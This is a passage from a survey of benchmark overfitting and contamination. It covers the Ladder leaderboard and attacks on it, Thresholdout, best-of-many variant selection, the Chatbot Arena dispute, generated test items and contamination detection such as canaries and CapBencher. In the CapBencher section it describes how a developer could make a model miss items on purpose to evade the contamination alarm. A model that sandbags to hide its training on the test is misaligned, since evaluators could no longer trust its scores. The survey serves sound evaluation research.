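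Each team has its own ladder, so the rules must stop people from opening several accounts. With a step of one percentage point, a team's published error can improve only about a hundred times, however many submissions it makes, so most replies repeat the previous one. This limits how many different sequences of replies a team could receive, and therefore how many different systems it could build in response. The guarantee for systems fixed in advance can then cover all of these systems at once.

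Blum and Hardt measure success by *leaderboard error*. This is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published best and the true error rate of the best system submitted so far. With a suitable step size, it is very likely to stay below a constant multiple of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions enters the error bound only through a logarithm, so even a million submissions do limited harm. But the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items, so halving it takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for ordinary sampling error. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items.

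The guarantee is loose for real tests. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives an error bound of 16 percentage points even before multiplying by the constant. The algorithm did much better in simulation, where Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Under a form of the voting attack adapted to the Ladder, the bias was no larger than chance would produce in the best of k random sets.

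Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, using their Ladder scoring method instead of Kaggle's. Across 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the rankings barely changed, and only a few places in the top ten moved. The Ladder would therefore have done honest contestants little harm, but this contest had hardly any overfitting for it to prevent.

### Attacks on the Ladder

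The voting attack stalls against the Ladder because, after a few lucky sets of answers, new random ones rarely beat the best score so far. Hardt found a way around this for an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items. The attacker gets these wrong on purpose to keep the best score low. To measure a new random guess at the hard items, the attacker submits it repeatedly, correcting a few more easy items each time, until the published score changes. The fewer corrections this takes, the better the guess. The attack works until there are no easy items left to correct.

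Hardt proved that if a method publishes scores close to the raw ones, it cannot guarantee an error that shrinks meaningfully faster than n^(−1/3). His *Shaky Ladder* adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score, which improves the rate to about n^(−2/5). In his simulations, noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random guess's score cancelled most of the advantage from voting. On 4,000 yes/no questions, that noise would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, enough to hide many of the differences contestants care about.

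Small test sets are more vulnerable to overfitting. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on the Ladder in contests to predict a number, such as a patient's memory test score. The attacker submits one simple model for each available variable and keeps the last variable that changed the published score, because it must have helped on the hidden data. The attacker then tries adding each of the other variables, and repeats the process.

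Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 120 cases, split about equally among training, public scoring and final scoring, with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds, the model's squared error on the public data was about 0.4, compared with about 1 for always predicting the average. On the final data, the expected error was still close to 1. The attack took almost 10,000 submissions, so a submission limit would have stopped it. Their own remedy is to publish an average score over random resamples of the test data, which makes small improvements harder to trace.

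### The reusable holdout

With the Ladder, contestants learn only about their best system. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, an algorithm that gives results for any system, as long as few of those results reveal overfitting. The analyst has full access to the training data but can use the held-out data only through the algorithm.

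When the analyst asks for a system's accuracy, the algorithm calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the held-out result was close. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold so the analyst can't find the exact held-out score by making tiny changes until the reply switches. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

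The noise provides *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect what an algorithm releases. If no single item has much influence on the replies, an analyst can't use them to fit a system to particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the algorithm can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

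The first experiment with Thresholdout used data in which the attributes had no real relation to the labels. It had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. With an ordinary held-out set, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst had access to the held-out data only through Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

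These results used looser settings than the proof requires. With the theorem's constants, answering 100 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would take more than five million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Language model developers also rarely have a training score that corresponds to a benchmark. However, the theorem allows any other estimate in its place, so a score on a public set of similar questions could be used.

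### How much overfitting do contests produce?

These attacks show what could happen, but the evidence from older image benchmarks and contests is more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, and tested existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

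The new images were probably harder, and adaptive overfitting was probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test had produced false progress, the newest models should have lost their advantage on the new images. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of the images. After correcting for it, they estimated that 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

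Kaggle provides a more direct comparison, because its contests have both public and final scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt likewise found that the top 50 submissions to the photograph contest did slightly worse on the public items than on the final ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

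Part of the explanation is that honest contestants don't submit random answers. Another part, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that many people check only whether their latest system clearly beats their previous best, and so follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it. These studies are weaker evidence about current leaderboards because they tested models trained for one task, before companies used benchmark scores to sell general-purpose language models.

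### Reporting the best of many variants

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose the developer tests 20 variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on the same 500 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant would score about 3.8 points too high.

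Variants of the same model usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because luck that all the variants share can't help one beat another. At a correlation of 0.46 the gain falls to about 2.8 points, and at 0.90 to 1.2.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined five variants of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 items) and GSM8K (1,319 items). The typical correlation between variants was about 0.90 when they pooled all the items but only 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. GSM8K produced 91% of the sampling variance in the equally weighted average, and the variants agreed much less on its items. Pooling the items therefore makes selection look less harmful than it is for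 a leaderboard that averages scores. The result also depends on how one models chance, since resampling whole MMLU subjects instead of individual questions raised the correlation for the averaged scores from 0.46 to 0.92.

Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each assumed correlation, how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead no longer showed a real advantage. In their scenarios, testing 27 related variants raises the margin needed to show a real advantage as much as testing between 5 and 19 independent ones.

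They then checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to rule out ordinary sampling error, even if the developer had tested only one variant. Accounting for selection can therefore change the verdict on at most three of these claims.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site has no answer key. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of direct comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the operators let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27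 variants before it released Llama 4.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found in simulations that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. It also tested several private variants on the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even if the models were identical or nearly identical.

The operators rejected the study. Co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The organisation said it invited every company to submit more models, and that a company's choice to run more tests was not unfair to others. It also said it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024.

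Part of the disagreement is about whether a higher score from repeated testing is false. With 3,000 votes per model against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so choosing the best of ten identical models would add about 10 points. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, assuming a normal distribution. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much users liked the answers. A company that chooses the best of such variants gets a model that voters prefer, but its ranking partly reflects how many attempts the company had.

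The operators' reply addresses who may run tests, but opening the tests to everyone doesn't remove the bias in the winner's score. The operators could remove that bias by scoring the chosen model only on votes cast after the company chose it. They could also publish how many variants each company tested, so readers could judge how much of a ranking came from extra attempts.

### Saturation is a different problem

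A test can also stop being useful because the best models all get nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, defines *saturation* as the point where the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the test has *stagnated*, and scores may separate again as models improve.

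The study covered 60 text benchmarks. For each one, the researchers took the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, s₁ − s₅, and divided it by an estimated standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is

exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and close to 0 when the gap is large. An index of 0.7 or more counted as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

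Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that designers should not rely on hidden test data alone to keep a benchmark useful. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones. If two of the four had been saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. A sample this small can't show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

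The evidence on age is also mixed. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend in the index was not statistically significant. In a statistical model that included several factors together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of items is partly due to the formula, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

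The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimated that error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of items as the sample size, so a test with 10,000 items counts as having 100. If the first and fifth models scored 90% and 88% on that test, the index would be about 0.8, which is high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the same gap would be clearly significant. When the researchers used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of the study's five.

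Scores on a saturated test can still be accurate. If five models can do nearly everything a test asks, they will all score near the top, whether or not the answers are secret. Adaptive overfitting inflates scores, and it can happen even on a test where every model still does badly. Testing the models on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty would distinguish the two, because overfitted scores would fall and scores on a saturated test would not. A saturated test needs harder items or more items, while an overfitted one needs new items that nobody has tuned a system to.

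## Can new or generated questions replace a secret test set?

Evaluators don't have to keep a test secret if its questions didn't exist when the model's training data ended, a date known as the model's *cutoff*. They can write new questions after that date, ask about events that haven't happened yet, or have a program generate a fresh set for each test. All three methods keep the exact item and its label out of the training data, but they differ in which other contamination routes they close:

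| Substitute | Routes closed | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Items written after the cutoff | Direct; temporal, if nobody knew the answer at the cutoff | Derivative, distributional, acquired |
| Questions about future events | Direct, temporal, acquired | Distributional |
| Generated items | Direct; derivative and temporal, if the items need no outside facts | Distributional, acquired |

Derivative contamination hardly applies to forecasting, because using the background documents is part of the skill.

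### Questions written after the cutoff

Competitions supply new questions every year. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which came out after every model's training cutoff. The makers of AutoFyn, a harness for long tasks, gave 7 points for a complete proof and none for a proof missing an essential step. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both with AutoFyn and with its provider's own coding agent. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 out of 42 with its provider's agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn. The models could not have learned the answers to these new problems in training, but GLM 5.2's score still depended on the harness.

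Contests also produce few questions. MathArena, which turns competitions into benchmarks, took 33 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2026, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses the set. MathArena excluded problems that require a proof or a construction because it marks only final answers. With 33 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 14 points either way.

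New questions don't stay new for long. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared models on competition problems from before and after their training cutoffs. Only 20% of the problems came from after Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff of January 2025.

One way to get a larger supply is to use ordinary text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) is a regularly updated benchmark that measures how well a model compresses recent writing of many kinds. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits. Nobody has to write labels, because the text itself is the answer. However, a new page may quote or paraphrase much older text, and *Uncheatable Eval* cautions that a recent publication date doesn't prove a test set is clean.

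### Questions that nobody can answer yet

A forecasting question has no label until the event happens or fails to happen. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

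*AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists three main benchmarks that keep adding questions: ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and a series run by the forecasting site Metaculus. ForecastBench, by Karger and colleagues, takes questions from public prediction markets and uses a language model to filter out poor ones. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, for a human comparison, ForecastBench's makers gave members of the public and forecasting experts 20 random questions each from a set of 200, then combined the answers.

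According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), expert "superforecasters" scored 0.096 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and the public scored about 0.121. The best models scored about 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. These models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from 2024, so the scores don't show how today's models compare with people. On any such test, a model that sees a market price can get a respectable score by copying it, so evaluators who want to measure the model's own judgement have to hide the price.

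*AIA Forecaster* also says that many of the questions have little practical relevance, such as those about chess players' ratings or podcast rankings.

### Search engines that return later pages

Waiting for events is slow, and the model may be out of date before it can be scored, so researchers often test forecasting on past events. They choose questions that were settled after the model's cutoff and let the model search only for pages from before each question's date. Any later page the search returns is a case of acquired contamination.

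*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked how well the date filters work. For 71% of 393 questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41% it returned a page that directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55% of 389 questions. Some publishers had updated old pages or added links to newer stories, and some pages carried the wrong date. When a model forecast from documents without leaks, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%. With documents that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the score was 0.10.

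The search engine's ranking can reflect later events even when pages that contain later facts are removed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The results prominently featured articles about conflict in the Middle East, while the same search for "June 18" did not. Even if every article were old, a forecaster could still infer from the selection which subject was about to matter. *Temporal Leakage* recommends frozen, dated copies of the web. The search program that ranks those copies would need to be equally old, or at least not have learned from later clicks.

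### A small generator

With a generator, the evaluator doesn't have to wait for contests or events. The following one produces arithmetic problems:

1. The *template* is: "{name} bakes {a} rolls an hour for {h} hours, sells {s} of them and packs the rest equally into {b} boxes. How many rolls are in each box?"
2. The variables have ranges: a from 10 to 40, h from 2 to 6, s from 5 to 100 and b from 2 to 12.
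3. Two constraints apply: s must be less than ah, and b must divide ah − s exactly.
4. The *solver* computes the label as (ah − s)/b.
5. The *seed*, a number the evaluator keeps secret, starts a random-number program that picks the values. The same seed always gives the same items.

If the program picks a = 24, h = 5, s = 36 and b = 7, the baker makes 120 rolls, sells 36 and packs 84, so the label is 12.

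The constraints are easy to get wrong. Without the first one, the program could pick a = 12, h = 3, s = 50 and b = 2. The baker would then sell 50 of 36 rolls, and the solver would compute a label of −7 without raising an error. Without the second, the program could put the 84 rolls into 8 boxes. A model might answer "10.5", "10 with four left over" or "it can't be done", and the grader would accept only 10.5. A mistake in the solver's formula is worse because it makes the label wrong for nearly every item from the template.

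Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple checked *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known benchmark of this kind, for such mistakes in several ways. They built its templates from existing questions, so they could confirm that the original values met the constraints and gave the original answer. They also read ten random items from each template and, after testing the models, rechecked any item that fewer than two models answered correctly.

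### A public generator with a secret seed

Publishing the generator lets outsiders look for faulty constraints and run the test themselves. If the evaluator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the seed before the test and reveals the seed afterwards, anyone can also rebuild the exact items. The evaluator could still have tried many seeds before committing to a convenient one. Combining the seed with a public random number drawn after the commitment, such as a lottery result, would prevent this. The seed must also be long enough that a developer can't generate every possible test in advance.

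Hiding the seed doesn't stop a developer from practising on the template. The bakery template has roughly 24,000 valid sets of values, and a developer could train on every one. A larger template wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can learn the method from a sample. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) found that training on generated variations made models more robust on such problems, and that harder variations helped more consistently than easy ones.

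Whether this training spoils the test depends on what the score is meant to show. The practice has taught the model to solve bakery problems, which is fine if that is all the score claims to measure, but it is distributional contamination if the score is supposed to represent mathematical reasoning. Angulo and colleagues recommend regenerating the items, but this works only if the developer hasn't trained on the same generator's output. Keeping the generator private as well would help, but outsiders could then no longer check the constraints.

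### When a language model writes the items or the labels

A language model can write more varied questions than a template, but it may reproduce questions from its own training data, which other models have probably seen too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) therefore advises benchmark designers to check model-written items for contamination. If the model also writes the labels, then wherever it labels a question incorrectly, the grader will mark a better model's correct answer wrong and reward any model that makes the same mistake.

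*HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese from Fudan University and Tencent, separates writing a problem from finding its answer. Students write short problems, and a group of AI agents makes them harder without solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then independently translate each finished problem into a formal model, and logic solvers compute the answers. A human expert, with help from an agent, checks the translations against the text and releases a problem only if both translations lead to the same answer. The benchmark can therefore include problems that its writers can't solve.

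The two translators could still share a misreading, so the expert also reviews answers that agree. Models that help settle what a problem means may also have an advantage on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came first and second on the main set, at least 16 points ahead of the other five models. They may also be the strongest models, and the published results can't separate the two explanations.

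### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to know whether high scores on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, reflected reasoning or memory. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 items from each, making 50 sets of 100 questions. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new sets than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

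In another version, GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that didn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five, and one model's accuracy fell by more than 65%. The researchers hypothesised that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate the solutions in their training data.

The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. A model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 points on 100 questions, and across 50 independent sets its best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* made a similar calculation and found less variation than chance would suggest. When it tested each model's drop separately, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions,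 and one did significantly better. A set of seven more or less independent models showed some evidence of an overall decline (p = 0.047).

The new questions may also have been harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, but the original question had 62, so the template could not have generated it. A post in ICLR Blogposts estimated from simple addition tests that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on this template by 4.5 points. The model's actual drop across the benchmark was 5.9 points.

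Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and analysed the results question by question. If p is the probability of a correct answer, their basic model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ

where V is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original, and uₜ allows each template to have its own difficulty. β₁ then measures the effect of being a generated question. It was significant for 8 of the 20 models, even before any correction for running 20 tests. Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the numbers in the generated questions were larger overall, and when they controlled for this, the effect stopped being significant for four of the eight. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

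These criticisms undermine a general claim about language models, but they don't rule out memorisation in the other models. With only 100 original questions, a true drop of four or five points in one model could easily go undetected.

### Newer models

The evidence for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is more favourable. For *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) had Claude and Gemini models reword each of 130 competition problems in four ways, then checked the results by hand. The numbers and answers stayed the same, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the rewordings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also hardly changed. But 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the rewordings, and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model, lost 11.5 points. The test can miss memorisation, because a model that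 recognised a reworded problem could still give the remembered answer.

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) changed the numbers in problems from American mathematics contests and reported that the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning fell by an average of 47.9% on the 2023 AMC set. This figure depends on a strict rule that gives credit for a problem only if the model solves all of its variants, up to five. A model with an independent 0.95 probability of solving each variant would pass all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

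The ordinary average can show a much smaller drop than the strict rule. One 7-billion-parameter model, Light-R1-7B-DS, scored 78.6% on the original problems, 75.8% on the variants and 54.9% under the strict rule, so most of its drop came from the scoring. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9% to 22.7% even on the ordinary average, a drop the strict rule does not explain. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 got all the originals right and still scored 96.4% under the strict rule. The strict rule is a fair measure of reliability, but comparing the averages is a better way to look for memorisation.

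*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated Apple's test, which adds irrelevant remarks to questions, on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its version, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new remarks. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. But many of the remarks could reasonably affect the answer, such as one that gave last month's price for the same item. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant, and on the questions with those remarks the models lost 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no loss.

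This suggests that ambiguous questions caused much of the original collapse. However, the margin of error on 117 questions is about 4 points at a score of 95%, and the language model that chose which questions to keep may have thrown out the remarks that mislead language models. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the remarks, compared with 12% for the first, and the drops were still too small to distinguish from zero. Human judges would be a better check.

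### Comparing scores from different sets

Generated sets differ in difficulty, so a model tested on this month's set may beat one tested on last month's only because its questions were easier. The simplest precaution is to give every model the same items. *LUCA* (2026), a test in which models experiment on simulated organisms, uses the same 20 random organisms in each condition for all ten systems. If older models are no longer available to take a new set, evaluators need another way to compare its difficulty with the old set's, such as including some of the same items in both.

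Averaging over several sets also helps, but only up to a point. Suppose there are T templates with K items from each. The variance of the average score is

B/T + W/(TK)

where B is the variance in difficulty between templates and W is the average variance among items from the same template. For a model with 80% accuracy, B and W add up to 0.16. If B is 0.06 and W is 0.10, one set from 100 templates has a standard error of 4 points. Fifty sets bring this down only to 2.5 points, because more items from the same templates don't reduce the first term. As evidence about problems in general, those 5,000 questions are worth about 260 independent ones. For comparing two sets built from the same templates, only the second term matters. Its standard error is 3.2 points for one set and 1 point for an average of ten.

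The model's randomness adds to this. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran models 30 times and found so much overlap between their scores that a single run of each could reverse the ranking. Evaluators therefore need several runs as well as several question sets.

An average can also hide the items on which a model fails. Mondorf and colleagues measured how far a model's response to an item was from its correct responses to other items from the same template. For Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong answer was further away than a right one 80% of the time. They then searched each template for values that increased this distance, and found drops in accuracy up to five times as large as with random values. Because the search depends on the model, each model gets its own set of difficult items. The results are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for ranking models.

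### Do generated items test a narrower skill?

*HyperLogic* argues that most generators of logic problems start from a formal structure and turn it into prose, so a solver mostly has to recover that structure. With a contract or a medical guideline, deciding how to represent the situation formally is a large part of the work. The leading models also score close to the maximum on several generated tests. On ZebraLogic, a set of generated logic puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored between 98.5% and 100%. On *HyperLogic*'s main set, they scored 77.6%, 45.6% and 51.8% respectively.

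The lower scores don't prove that written problems are broader. On FOLIO, an older test with hand-written premises, the same three models were only 1.5 points apart, and the students' original problems for *HyperLogic* hardly separated the models either. The spread appeared after the agents made the problems longer and more complicated, which a template designer can also do. *HyperLogic*'s hardest set provides better evidence. No model exceeded 16% on it without tools. When the models could write programs to do the searching, the best score rose to 55.7%, and adding the software library used to compute the labels raised it only to 57.0%. Much of the remaining difficulty was probably in representing the problem correctly, a step that most generators remove.

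A generator can also produce tasks other than word problems. In *LUCA*, the models had to predict how an organism with 20 genes would behave, diagnose what was wrong with a diseased one, and repair it. Prediction scores were fairly high for every model, while scores for diagnosis and repair differed widely. The designers could also change the organism's biology in ways that written questions about real biology wouldn't allow. When they reversed the sign of every regulatory link between genes, prediction scores didn't change significantly for six of the seven language models, which suggests that those models weren't relying on remembered biology.

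## How can one tell that a model has trained on the test?

Many of the benchmarks that developers still quote have been public for years, so new questions come too late for the scores they have already published. Anyone who reads such a score has to judge after the fact whether the model had seen the test. The methods for doing this differ mainly in what the investigator needs:

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can miss |
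|---|---|---|
| Text overlap search | The training data | Reworded items |
| Canary string | A marker in the files before release | Copies without the marker |
| Capped benchmark | Altered items and random keys before release | Leaks of the true answers |
| Likelihood test | The probabilities the model gives to text, and comparable unseen items | Items seen only a few times |
| Item-order test | The same probabilities | Items that leaked one at a time |
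| Activation probe | The weights, and comparable unseen items | Possibly even items seen many times |
| Matched twin | A second, unexposed set of equal difficulty | Small effects, especially in strong models |
| Recitation | Ordinary access to the model | Anything the model learned but doesn't repeat |

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for the test in the training data. A program cuts each test item into overlapping runs of n words, called *n-grams*, and searches the data for them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that only this method shows which documents leaked. The result depends on n, because short runs match common phrases and long ones miss lightly edited copies. Braun notes that the best-known searches, of GPT-3's training data and of the public web collection C4, used different values of n and cleaned the text differently, so their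 results aren't directly comparable. The search can't find reworded items, and few developers let outsiders see their data.

### Canary strings and watermarks

A *canary string* is a unique marker that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can use it to filter the files out of their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model reproduces it. A model has almost no chance of guessing a long random string, so reproducing one is strong evidence that the model trained on text that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tasks, includes a canary string, but Braun reports that the practice hasn't spread. The popular benchmarks HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have none.

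*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, describes how to run the check. A program first looks for an exact copy of the 28-character string in the model's output, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then looks for near copies by sliding a window of 28 characters along the output and calculating

1 − d/L

where d is the number of single-character changes that would turn the window into the string, and L is the length of the longer of the two. The threshold for a near copy has to be strict, because only the last six characters look random. A model that guessed the rest from the benchmark's name would already score at least 22/28, or 0.79.

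The makers put the same string in their public files and on every private item. They argue that if a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public files, the private items must have leaked. But anyone can download the public files, so it is hard to establish that the developers never had access. The paper also prints the string, so a model could learn it without seeing any of the items. Separate strings for the public and private files would make it clearer which had leaked.

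A model that doesn't reproduce the canary string may still have trained on the test. Someone who copies the questions to another website may leave the string out, and a developer who wants to cheat can delete it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) acknowledges that canaries work only if developers look for them and respect them.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) puts the marker in the wording instead. A language model rewrites the questions with a slight, secret preference for certain words, and a model that trains on them picks up some of that preference. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens that included watermarked tests. They converted the strength of the preference into a p-value, the probability of finding one at least as strong in a model that never saw the test.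 This marker is harder to delete than a canary but, like a canary, must be added before the test is released.

### A ceiling on honest scores

*CapBencher*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes a benchmark on which a model that has memorised the answers can score higher than any model could be expected to without having seen them. Each question has several correct answers, and the makers pick one at random and publish only that one as the key. For example, an item might read: "What is 7 × 8? Add either 1 or 2 to the result, choosing at random, and give only the final number." Both 57 and 58 are correct, and a coin toss decides which one goes in the key.

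A model that can do the multiplication but hasn't seen the key will match it half the time, however it chooses between 57 and 58, because its choice is independent of the coin toss. The highest expected accuracy without seeing the key, which *CapBencher* calls the *Bayes accuracy*, is therefore 50% with two equally likely answers, or 1/c with c of them.

On 500 items of this kind, a perfect model that has not seen the keys would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 points. It would have roughly a 1% chance of scoring above 50 + 2.33 × 2.24, or about 55.2%, so a model that matches 277 or more of the 500 keys has probably seen some of them. Models that make mistakes and have not seen the keys would score lower, and are even less likely to reach this threshold. An evaluator who tests a hundred models should set a higher threshold, since about one in a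 hundred perfect models would reach this one by luck.

The alarm is less sensitive for weaker models. Suppose a model has memorised the keys to a share m of the items and can solve a share a of the rest. Its expected score is

m + (1 − m)a/2

If the model can solve every item, memorising a tenth of the keys raises its expected score to 55%, and it will set off the alarm a little under half the time. If it can solve only 60% of the items, it would have to memorise about 36% of the keys before its expected score reached the alarm threshold.

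The random keys also make rankings noisier. *CapBencher* reports that models keep the same order, which is true of their expected scores. But the gaps shrink by half while chance variation grows. Suppose two models would score 90% and 86% on 500 ordinary items. The 4-point gap is about 1.9 times its standard error, if the two scores are independent. With random keys, the expected scores are 45% and 43%, and the gap is only 0.6 times its standard error. The evaluator would need about nine times as many items to separate the models as well as the ordinary items did.

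The alarm also doesn't go off if the true answers leak without the keys. A model that has memorised "7 × 8 = 56" still has to guess between 57 and 58, so its expected score is at most 50%. If a model can solve 60% of the items, leaked answers could raise its score from 30% to 50%, and it would look like a model that can solve every item without the leak. The published keys also reveal part of the answer, since a key of 57 means that the product is 55 or 56. A dishonest developer who has the keys could also deliberately make the model get some items wrong to stay below the alarm's threshold.

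An earlier workshop version, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* (2025), presented the method as a test for contaminated training data. It reported accurate detection in experiments on many benchmarks, models and training methods. The ICML version extends the claim to other kinds of overfitting, including tuning to a leaderboard, and supports it with theory and experiments. In all these cases, the method can only detect information about the keys.

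### Testing whether text is familiar

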